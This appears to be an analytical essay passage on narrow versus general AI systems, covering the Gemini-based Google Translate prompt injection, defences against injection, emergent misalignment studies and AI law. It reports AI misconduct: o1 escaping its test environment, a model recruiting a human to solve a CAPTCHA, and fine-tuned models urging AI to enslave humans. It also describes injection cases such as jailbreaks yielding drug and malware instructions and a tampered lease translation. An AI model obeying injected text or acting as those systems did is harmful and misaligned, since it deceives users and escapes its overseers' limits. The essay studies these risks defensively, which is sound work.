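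His other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by taking no action, so he concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Language models fit this argument poorly, because they gained much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything. Gwern replies that predicting text written by people teaches a model to imitate agents, and he was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do it.

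The spread of AI agents by 2026 supports his economic prediction. Developers now routinely connect a language model to a browser, a code editor or an email account and let it take many steps without asking. AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superhuman AI. Drexler also describes a proliferation of agentic systems in *Orchestrating Intelligence*.

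Drexler counted stable, task-focused agents among AI services, and argued only that agents with open-ended goals would add little that services could not provide. He also thought people would have weak incentives to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are high, speed matters less and there is time to evaluate advice. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems made of several components have become dominant, and that agentic workflows organise task-focused behaviour.

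Much therefore depends on whether an agent's job ends. A coding agent given an hour to fix one bug in one project can act, but its job ends, whereas an agent told to keep increasing a shop's profits has a job without an end. We can tell little about the balance between these kinds from the number of agents in use, so Gwern can be right about the demand for systems that act while Drexler is right that most of them do bounded work.

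Ngo expected companies to lose their commercial reason for keeping a chief executive once the executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's way of carrying it out. A company's AI services might then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. By 2023 Drexler still saw mostly services, but he wrote that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that the development of such agents seemed likely despite their reduced value.

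### Broad knowledge without broad aims

Drexler argues that a system's knowledge can grow without its aims growing too, if training selects for one task and each job ends. He rejects limiting a translation system's knowledge as a way to make it safe, because translation improves with knowledge of history, chemistry, psychology and many other subjects.

His evidence came from Google's translation research. One network with 278 million weights, the same number as a network for a single language pair, learned to translate 12 pairs and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. It represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language, which suggested that it had learned something about meaning in general. A later design had 137 billion weights. Although these networks only translated, they held far more knowledge than a dictionary.

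Language models then handled a much wider range of tasks. In 2023 Drexler concluded that they showed intelligence can emerge without goals. But the same model could also act as a system that pursues a goal, or propose a plan for conquering the world, depending on the prompt. He called this update "far from reassuring". He still thought his general picture fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt general models to focused roles through further training and instructions. He expected people with bad intentions to be the main threat.

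Drexler's inference from translation to other tasks has a weak point here. A narrow translator may have broad knowledge, but it was trained to use that knowledge only for translation, whereas a general-purpose model can use its knowledge for many tasks, depending on the text it receives. Both take in and return text, so the interface no longer distinguishes them. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A general-purpose model in the translator's slot, such as the one Google Translate adopted in late 2025, can both translate and plan a path. The instruction to translate makes other behaviour less likely but does not remove the ability.

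### Limits around each part and around the whole

Developers can control what goes into and comes out of a model even if they cannot read its internals and its training no longer guarantees a single use. Drexler argues that this works whatever happens inside the model. A model cannot use information that was missing from both its training data and its input, except what it can infer, and inference has limits. Nobody could work out the contents of an encyclopedia article from physics alone. The same limit applies to several models working together, because a model cannot pass on information it doesn't have, even in a code that people cannot read.

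Developers can also make a model smaller, restart it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing, train it on a restricted set of tasks, or make it use an outside tool for part of its work. Calls to outside tools are visible, so unusual ones could trigger a warning even if nobody could read the system's reasons for making them. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, and a warning could follow if it started to use services for making nerve poisons. He presents these as possible measures and does not claim that any one is enough.

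Limits on information protect much less when the training data covers most of what people have written. A translator trained only on hotel websites contains no information about computer security, while a general-purpose model usually contains a good deal. Limits on access do not weaken in this way. Mozilla's barriers around the Firefox translator would keep a general-purpose model from reaching files and the network just as they do the present one, provided the barriers have no flaw the model could exploit.

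Limiting the means as well as the task matters more for capable models. If Anyone Builds It recounts how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Neither case requires a long-term aim, since both models had limited tasks that did not restrict how they could complete them.

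Limiting each part of a system also does not necessarily limit the whole. Suppose a shop owner's program prompts a language model for the next step to raise profits. The program carries out the answer, adds the result to a log, and sends the log back with the same question. Each call turns text into text and ends within seconds, and the model's weights never change. Taken one call at a time, the model looks just like Drexler's translator. Yet the whole program can pursue one aim for years, with the log as its memory. Gathering resources then serves that aim, because a bigger advertising budget in March raises profits in April. Many agents built on language models work roughly this way.

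Drexler warned that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, that connected services might together behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that avoiding this needed further study. He also described a learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause one.

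Harm can also arise without a single aim directing the whole system. Drexler points out that an economy accumulates resources and improves its technology although nobody directs all of it. AI services would do the same, since companies keep and extend the ones that make money. He rightly distinguishes this from an agent with a will of its own, but he acknowledges that a service that makes a game more addictive can also prosper this way.

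Ngo argued that to combine bounded services for a new and complicated job, the service overseeing them would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow its plans over long periods. If this overseer had a goal, it could use every bounded service to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

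Clark quotes a start-up, Noeri, which reports that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform the most capable single models. This gives some support to Drexler's view that collections of parts can keep up with single models. But the directing model is the component that Ngo worried about, and its small size does not make its task bounded.

In the shop example, the loop, the log and the budget are part of the code around the model. An engineer can read them, stop the loop after 20 steps, erase the log each night, or require a person to approve any payment above £100. These limits apply to the system that has the long-term aim, whereas further limits on each call to the model would leave that aim in place.

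Drexler also proposes having AI systems check one another. The systems might collude, but Drexler lists conditions that make this hard. There should be many systems with different training and information, some should be assigned to find fault, and none should remember earlier rounds. A single honest critic can then expose a bad plan. As with panels of model judges, however, extra critics add little if they all make the same mistakes.

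Real services may be less varied than Drexler expected, because companies often build different services on the same few general-purpose models. In 2023, he answered that further training and different prompts can diversify them. Developers would have to measure how much independence this creates.

### Which limits reduce which risks

The arguments above concern loss of control. A limit that helps against that may do nothing about an ordinary mistranslation or a scam with a cloned voice. The table compares four kinds of limit. Inputs here include the training data. Reach means the files, networks, machines and accounts that a system can affect directly. Duration covers running time, memory and the number of steps. Each entry assumes that the surrounding code enforces the limit on the whole system, including any loop that calls the model again.

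| Limit on | Error | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Helps if the code rejects requests unlike those the developers tested. Removing useful context can cause new errors. | Helps if the data leaves out dangerous knowledge, or if the service checks consent. Does nothing when a harmful request looks ordinary. | Helps by leaving less information to plan with. Offers little protection if the model has trained on most of the web. |
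| Outputs | Helps a great deal when rules can list the acceptable answers. Does nothing about a wrong choice among permitted answers. | Helps if no permitted output is useful for harm. Does nothing when the normal product, such as a cloned voice, is what the criminal wants. | Helps by leaving little room for plans or leaked data. A choice between "approve" and "reject" can still have large effects. |
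| Reach | Does not make errors rarer. Limits the damage software does directly, but not what people do after reading a wrong output. | Prevents a user from turning the system's own access against others. Does nothing once the user copies the output and uses it elsewhere. | Helps most, because the system cannot directly seize resources or disable its controls. Fails if the barrier has a flaw or people carry out harmful advice. |
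| Duration | Stops an error from spreading to later jobs through memory. Does nothing about an error within one job. | Slows down abuse on a large scale. Does nothing about a single harmful request, and a user can start again. | Helps by cutting off long plans and making early resource-gathering pointless. Fails if another program saves the results and continues the plan. |

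## General-purpose models used as narrow components

A developer can also use a general-purpose model as the translation component of an app. The surrounding code adds an instruction such as "Translate this French text into English" to the user's sentence, sends both to a large language model and displays the reply. The rest of the program needs no changes because it still sends text and gets text back.

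### Why companies make the switch

Google says it uses Gemini in Google Translate because it handles idioms better. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, gives the example "stole my thunder". A word-for-word Spanish translation would refer to literal thunder, but Gemini produced *me robó todo el protagonismo*, roughly "took all the limelight from me". A narrow translation model learns mainly from texts that people have translated, whereas a general-purpose model has also seen such phrases in a huge amount of untranslated text.

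A large language model can also read a whole document at once. Firefox translates sentence by sentence, so it cannot use a mention of a courtroom in one paragraph to decide whether the French word "avocat" in the next means "lawyer" or "avocado".

A company may also hope to maintain fewer models. Firefox needs 108 for its 55 languages, while one general-purpose model could cover them all and do related tasks. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes buttons Google added to Translate in February 2026 that explain when to use a particular phrase and answer follow-up questions. A model that can only translate could not write those explanations. But Google still runs its older translation model alongside Gemini, so it has not yet reduced the number it maintains.

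The best evidence of higher translation quality comes from human ratings at the 2025 WMT translation conference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Automatic scores had favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT in all but one pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

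Google cites WMT's 2025 results to support its claim that Translate's new quality is state-of-the-art. The exact model behind the service is not public, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. If Google chose a smaller, cheaper Gemini model, its translations may be worse than those rated at WMT.

Other tests compare quality with cost. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), commercial frontier models scored between 84.21 and 85.94 on COMET for legal texts, and small models with extra training scored between 79.47 and 83.08. The best small model was only about one point behind the weakest frontier model. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) estimated that running a model with 9 billion weights on about 18,100 sentence pairs cost between $0.02 and $0.17 more than the alternatives, and concluded that the increase was not justified. At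 the upper figure, a service translating a billion similar sentences a day would pay about $9,400 more per day.

Customers may pay the same for a language model as for a specialised one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists its translation language model at $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output, which Google describes as equivalent to the price of its specialised model. Google recommends the specialised model for websites and news, and the language model for messages and social media posts.

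A newer model can improve the quality of live speech translation but also add delay. Google began releasing Gemini 4 Live Translate on 2 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports Google's measurements on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs.

| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic quality score, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
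| Wait before the first translated sound | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Average delay between a word and its translation | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |

Specialised models remain competitive when the job is narrow enough. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) describes two small models that translate English subtitles into the Chinese used in Taiwan, taking about half a second per subtitle on an ordinary processor. The larger one, with 1.7 billion weights, beat Google Translate when language models judged the results. The test covered only one language pair and 1,820 subtitles, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

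Many specialised translation systems now begin as general-purpose models. Most teams at WMT in 2025 used large language models, usually after fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of the desired task). *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to shrink such models for translation under limits on memory and delay. A model's size and assigned task therefore no longer show whether it can do only one thing.

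### How Google Translate came to answer questions

Google added Gemini to Translate in stages. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes an early version that let some iPhone users choose between "Fast" and "Advanced" modes. Advanced mode used Gemini and worked only between English and French or Spanish. On 12 December 2025, Google announced a wider release in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Users could still choose the older model, which Google later labelled "Classic".

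In early February 2026, the Tumblr user Argumate showed that when text submitted to Google Translate contained a question and an instruction to answer it, the service sometimes answered. This is a prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text that the surrounding code supplied only as material to process.

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt on 7 February to replicate Argumate's examples. The test used Firefox on a Windows computer with a connection routed through Chicago. All of the examples worked again except a question about Google's founders, which Google Translate refused to answer. Asking whether the model was conscious worked in about half of the attempts.

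The behaviour occurred when translating from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. The service translated embedded instructions normally if they were in French, German or Japanese, and rewording the English instruction usually stopped it from working. The author suggested that the successful wording might resemble something in the model's training, but had no firm explanation.

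Other forum users got different results on different devices. One could reproduce the behaviour in Firefox on a desktop, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Another had to turn on automatic language detection. By 10 February, some could not reproduce it at all. At a success rate of 50%, five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so people who tried repeatedly were probably getting a different model or a changed version. Google often tests several versions at once, which makes it hard to tell a fix from a difference between users.

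Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) and Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* both traced the problem to Gemini. Both reported that it affected only Advanced mode and that switching to Classic avoided it.

The answers received a lot of attention because they described the model as conscious, but they are poor evidence of what it is or experiences. In other attempts, the answers described it as a teacher with a family, and one question about its hair produced a template with the colour left blank. One forum user argued that the model was producing examples of possible answers, which fits these results better.

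The range of unrelated tasks the translator could do matters more for safety. It added numbers, named the capital of France and expanded a sentence into a short story. The Decoder reports that Pliny the Liberator, known for bypassing language models' safeguards, used the method to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware.

Google had not commented publicly when these reports appeared, and it does not seem to have announced a fix since. Later in February it introduced the buttons for asking about a translation, which made answering questions an official feature. The buttons do not address the fault, because they handle questions the user chooses to ask, whereas an injected instruction may come from a stranger who wrote the text. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026) reports that Advanced mode reached the Android app in Japan in September 2026 and that users there could still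 switch to Classic.

Google's bug bounty programme for AI products pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, but not for prompt injections that only affect content. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the company wants people to report those through the products themselves.

### What failed and what held

Replacing the model did not change Google Translate's interface, which still accepted text and returned text. It also gave the product no new access to the outside world, and nobody reported that an injection had opened a file, sent a message or changed an account.

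The interface had never required the output to be a translation. The older model produced translations, good or bad, because it had learned to do little else. Google's engineers may have come to rely on that without documenting it as a requirement. The new model had learned to do more, so its output was no longer limited to translations.

The consequences depend on who wrote the text. A person who asks the translator for a joke deceives nobody. If the person asks how to make a drug, the translator becomes a way to bypass the safeguards of Google's chatbot, although the same information may be available elsewhere.

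Text from a third party is more worrying. Suppose a landlord sends a tenant a French lease that requires a deposit of two months' rent, with a hidden instruction to translate the amount as one month. A narrow translator might get the number wrong by accident, but the landlord could not easily choose the error. A general-purpose model might follow the instruction and produce a fluent English lease with the landlord's chosen amount, which a tenant who reads no French would probably sign. The LessWrong author did not test whole documents, web pages or Google's service for programmers, but noted that attacks on these could affect more people.

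A company may also send a translation to another model. Suppose a shop translates a customer's email and passes it to an assistant that can issue refunds, and the email contains an instruction, in French, to refund €500. A translator that works perfectly will translate the instruction into English, and the assistant may obey it. Preventing injections in the translator therefore does not protect the programs that use its output.

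### Why instructions and content are hard to separate

Conventional software had a similar problem with databases. A program might build a database command by inserting a customer's name into its text. An attacker could then enter a "name" that contained another command, and the database would execute it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats anything entered as a name as data and doesn't execute it.

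A language model normally receives the developer's instruction and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can add markers to show where the user's text begins and train the model to ignore instructions after that point. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model more likely to ignore those instructions. No part of the program prevents the later tokens from influencing what the model does.

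A model used for translation cannot skip the instructions in its input, because it has to translate them. *Ne prenez pas plus de 350 mg* is an instruction, and so are most lines of a recipe or a safety manual. A filter that removed commands from the input would delete the dosage limit from a medicine leaflet. The model has to recognize the French sentence as an instruction not to take more than 350 mg, and then write the same instruction in English.

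A model can understand an instruction without following it. Firefox's translator has to represent the difference between a command and a statement, but its training never rewarded it for carrying out a command. A model that has learned both to translate instructions and to follow them has to infer from context which to do, so it may follow an instruction it was meant to translate.

Researchers noticed this before Google changed its service. *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (2023) called it the "prompt trap". A model that takes its task from a prompt may have trouble translating another prompt. In an example from *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), a larger version of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gave a detailed answer to a question about the colour of veins instead of translating it. The GPT-3.5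 models translated the question correctly, so susceptibility does not simply rise or fall with capability. Later that year, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* gave developers a way to test for the fault.

### Whether further training makes a general model narrow

Developers can fine-tune a general-purpose model on translations to try to make it only translate. Drexler expected training for a task to keep a system focused on that task, but for fine-tuned models this depends on what the examples contain and what the model could do before fine-tuning.

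Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a million French sentences paired with English translations. Each example makes the model more likely to translate similar input, but none penalises it for still being able to do arithmetic. If only 50 of the million contain both a question and an instruction to answer it, the training also has little effect on how the model handles such texts. The developer could add thousands of injection attempts with correct translations, which should help with similar attempts, but an attacker can look for wording that the examples missed.

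In a 2023 paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects the abilities a small network already has. Fine-tuning usually left those abilities in place and added a small change, which the researchers called a wrapper, that affected when the network used them. When an old ability seemed to have disappeared, a little further training often brought it back. Larger models may behave differently. Google has not confirmed that it fine-tuned the model in Google Translate, but if it did, Translate's answers fit the same pattern.

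Fine-tuning does weaken some abilities, though not necessarily those a developer would choose. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, a 2024 paper by David Stap and colleagues, found that fine-tuning language models on translations improved their general translation quality but made them worse at adjusting formality and at learning technical vocabulary from a few examples. A developer could therefore lose some of the benefits of a general-purpose model without removing its ability to follow injected instructions.

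Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security holes but did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

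Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code, but had the user in each request explicitly ask for insecure examples for a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. They had picked the eight questions to illustrate the effect, and the rate of misaligned answers was much lower on a wider set.

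Later experiments produced the effect in other models and with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues induced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. An expanded version of Betley and colleagues' study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50%. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect, so it need not be permanent if developers detect it.

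These experiments used harmful training examples, so they don't show that training on accurate translations makes a model malicious. But a translation company's contractor might supply training data in which one medicine's warnings are consistently mistranslated, and a test of translation quality could miss any malicious behaviour this caused elsewhere. Removing the bad examples after training would not undo any broader effect on the weights. The company should therefore also test a fine-tuned model on questions outside translation. The app is supposed to send it none, but an injected instruction could bring out behaviour that ordinary requests do not.

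### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What an injected text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to translate | Weaker handling of idiom and context, and often more models to maintain | Cause an ordinary mistranslation |
| Training and filters against injection | Constant updating, and false alarms on genuine instructions | Succeed with a wording the defences miss |
| Checks on the output | Extra computation, and rejection of some good translations | Add or change a few words |
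| Code that fixes the permitted actions in advance | Less flexibility | Corrupt the content that those actions use |

The simplest protection against injection is a translation model trained only on sentences paired with their translations. In its training data, the correct output for a question is the same question in another language. Google already has such a model in Classic mode. It also lets cloud customers choose between a specialised model and a language model, as Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* explains. A small model adapted from a general-purpose one may not give the same protection. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, describes OMT-LLAMA, a model trained to follow a variety of translation instructions. This training makes it more adaptable but may also leave it more open to injection than a model that takes no instructions.

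Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several defences used in other Gemini products. Learned classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and the code surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Ordinary code removes suspicious links, and the system asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. Translate needs a different balance from an email assistant because it must translate the whole text, including suspicious paragraphs that an email assistant could often discard.

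These defences make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for many of them were near zero.

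Developers can instead check whether the output looks like a translation. A language detector would catch a French answer where the user wanted English, but it is unreliable for closely related languages. Kocmi and colleagues ran one on the WMT systems and flagged any system with more than 10% of its outputs apparently in the wrong language. This check flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, mainly because the detector confused Serbian with Croatian and Bosnian. When the researchers converted the text to Cyrillic, the detector recognised it correctly. The flags for Marathi were more often justified, since some outputs did contain Hindi.

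Kocmi and colleagues also gave a quality estimation model three kinds of text:

| Output | Average score |
|---|---|
| A human translation | 0.55 |
| First half copied from the source, second half translated | 0.38 |
| The whole source copied without translation | 0.23 |

The model could detect large failures of this kind. But a one-word answer added to the end of a correct translation of the question would probably change the score little, and a lease with the wrong deposit might score almost as well as a correct one.

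The surrounding code could also run Classic and Advanced modes on the same text and show the Classic translation whenever the two differ too much. An injection would then have to work on both models or stay within the permitted difference. Classic would be the fallback, like the safe controller in a runtime assurance system, and a small translation model takes little compute to run. But the two models should differ most on idioms, where Gemini is supposed to be better. If Classic translates "stole my thunder" literally, a strict comparison would reject Gemini's good translation and show the bad one. A looser comparison would keep Gemini's but might also let through a changed number. A separate rule that compares numbers would catch the altered deposit if the lease gave it in figures.

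When a model can take actions as well as write text, the surrounding code can set those actions before the model reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (June 2025), recommends that once a model has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

Suppose a hotel manager asks an assistant to translate new booking emails and save them in a folder. If one model reads the emails and chooses each action, a guest could email it instructions to forward every other booking to an outside address. In the safer design, the program sets three steps as soon as the manager makes the request: open the new emails, translate each one separately, and save the results in the bookings folder. The model that translates the emails cannot send anything. A malicious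 email can spoil its own translation, but it cannot add a step or expose another guest's booking.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a more flexible version called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use any tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary code runs the program and records where each piece of information came from, so it can apply rules such as "never send a booking to an address that came from an email". CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for a system without the protection.

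Fixing the steps in advance does not guarantee that the data is right. If the manager asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the amount still has to come from the document, and a prompt injection in it could increase the amount without changing the sequence of actions. The code could require approval for payments above £100, but would let through a false invoice for £90. The steps also cannot be fixed in advance for some requests, such as when the manager tells the assistant to do whatever a guest's email asks, because the choice of action then has to depend on untrusted text.

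Using conventional code to limit a model's actions adds little protection to Google Translate, because its only action was already to display text. It would protect a shop that feeds translated emails to an assistant with access to refunds, because the shop's code could limit each refund to the price of the customer's order, regardless of what is in the email.

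## How laws separate narrow uses from general systems

An app that uses Gemini to translate French has a bounded task, but the model inside it can do many others. Whether the app counts as narrow under the law depends on the legal test. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried four tests: what a system is meant to be used for, how many tasks its model can do, how large the model and its developer are, and whether the system has certain dangerous abilities.

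Three systems are useful for comparing these tests. The first is a small neural normalizer that turns "2 kg" into "two kilograms" for a speech app. The second is a small company's translation app, which sends users' text to another company's large language model. The third is a narrow model that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and an employer uses the scores to rank applicants.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

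The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A system's risk class depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

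A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. The list applies regardless of how many tasks the model can do.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies to four kinds of task, and the Act's introductory recitals give examples of each.

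| Exempt task | Example from the recitals |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Finding duplicates among a large number of applications |
| Improving the result of work a person has completed | Polishing the language of a drafted document |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher's grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern |
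| Preparing for an assessment | Translating initial documents |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these tasks. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work. A program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table could qualify for the exemption because it does a narrow procedural task. If its developers added a column predicting how well each applicant would do the job, the program would lose the exemption.

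Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must record their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. A 2026 amendment reduced the information they must register, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The exemption is based on the assumption that preparatory work has little effect on the decision that follows. But Israeli police relied on this kind of preparation when they arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning". If a European police force translated posts in the same way to choose suspects, its software supplier could point out that the recitals give translation as an example of preparatory work. A regulator could answer that a translation leading to an arrest materially influences the outcome. The wording allows both arguments because it states a general test of risk and then applies the exemption when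 any one of the four conditions holds.

The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators wanted more time because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

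The delay could also have a lasting effect. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches an applicant ranker in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties as long as it makes no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

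A ranker launched a month later would need a risk-management process, training data that its provider has examined for bias, automatic logs, accuracy tests and a way for people to oversee it. The provider could still retrain it without a new assessment if the first assessment had covered the change. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way.

### Duties that follow the general-purpose model

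The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the definition if it is too narrow, as in the Commission's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech.

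Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

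The translation company does not take on these duties by sending text to someone else's model. It could do so by modifying the model heavily. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of the computation used for the original training. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 9 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have taken

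6 × 9 billion × 10 trillion = 5.4 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 1.8 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on a million sentence pairs of 60 tokens each takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 55,000 times less. Almost any company that adapts a model for translation will stay far below the limit.

The company also has its own duties as the app's provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to any organisation that puts its brand on a system that creates content, and most of them will need their model supplier's help to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark generated text, audio and images so that software can detect their origin. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,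 whichever is higher. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks.

The marking rule has an exception for systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A translator changes every word but is supposed to preserve the meaning, so a company could argue that the exception covers it. If the exception does not apply, the mark identifies the text as machine-made but does not protect against errors, so the tenant in the earlier example would receive a correctly marked lease with the wrong deposit. Neither the transparency rules nor the model supplier's duties require the app to resist prompt injection or to check its translations.

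### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are mainly about catastrophes. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

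SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law places the heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

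RAISE also uses the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days.

Most narrow models meet neither condition for a frontier model. If Mozilla trained Firefox's English-to-Portuguese teacher model, which has 192.75 million weights, on 10 billion tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one eight-millionth of the threshold. A model that ranks applicants would not qualify at any size, because it is not designed for general output.

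The company behind the translation app is not a frontier developer either, because it did not train the model. Its supplier may be one, and would then have to consider whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but not whether it translates dosage warnings correctly.

An advantage of counting operations is that a developer can calculate the total before training begins. But the count measures the computation used in training and only indirectly what the model can do, so as methods improve, developers can build equally capable models below a fixed threshold. For this reason, SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

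### A proposed ban based on listed abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit certain abilities outright. Their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a broader definition that includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because current models already match people at many tasks.

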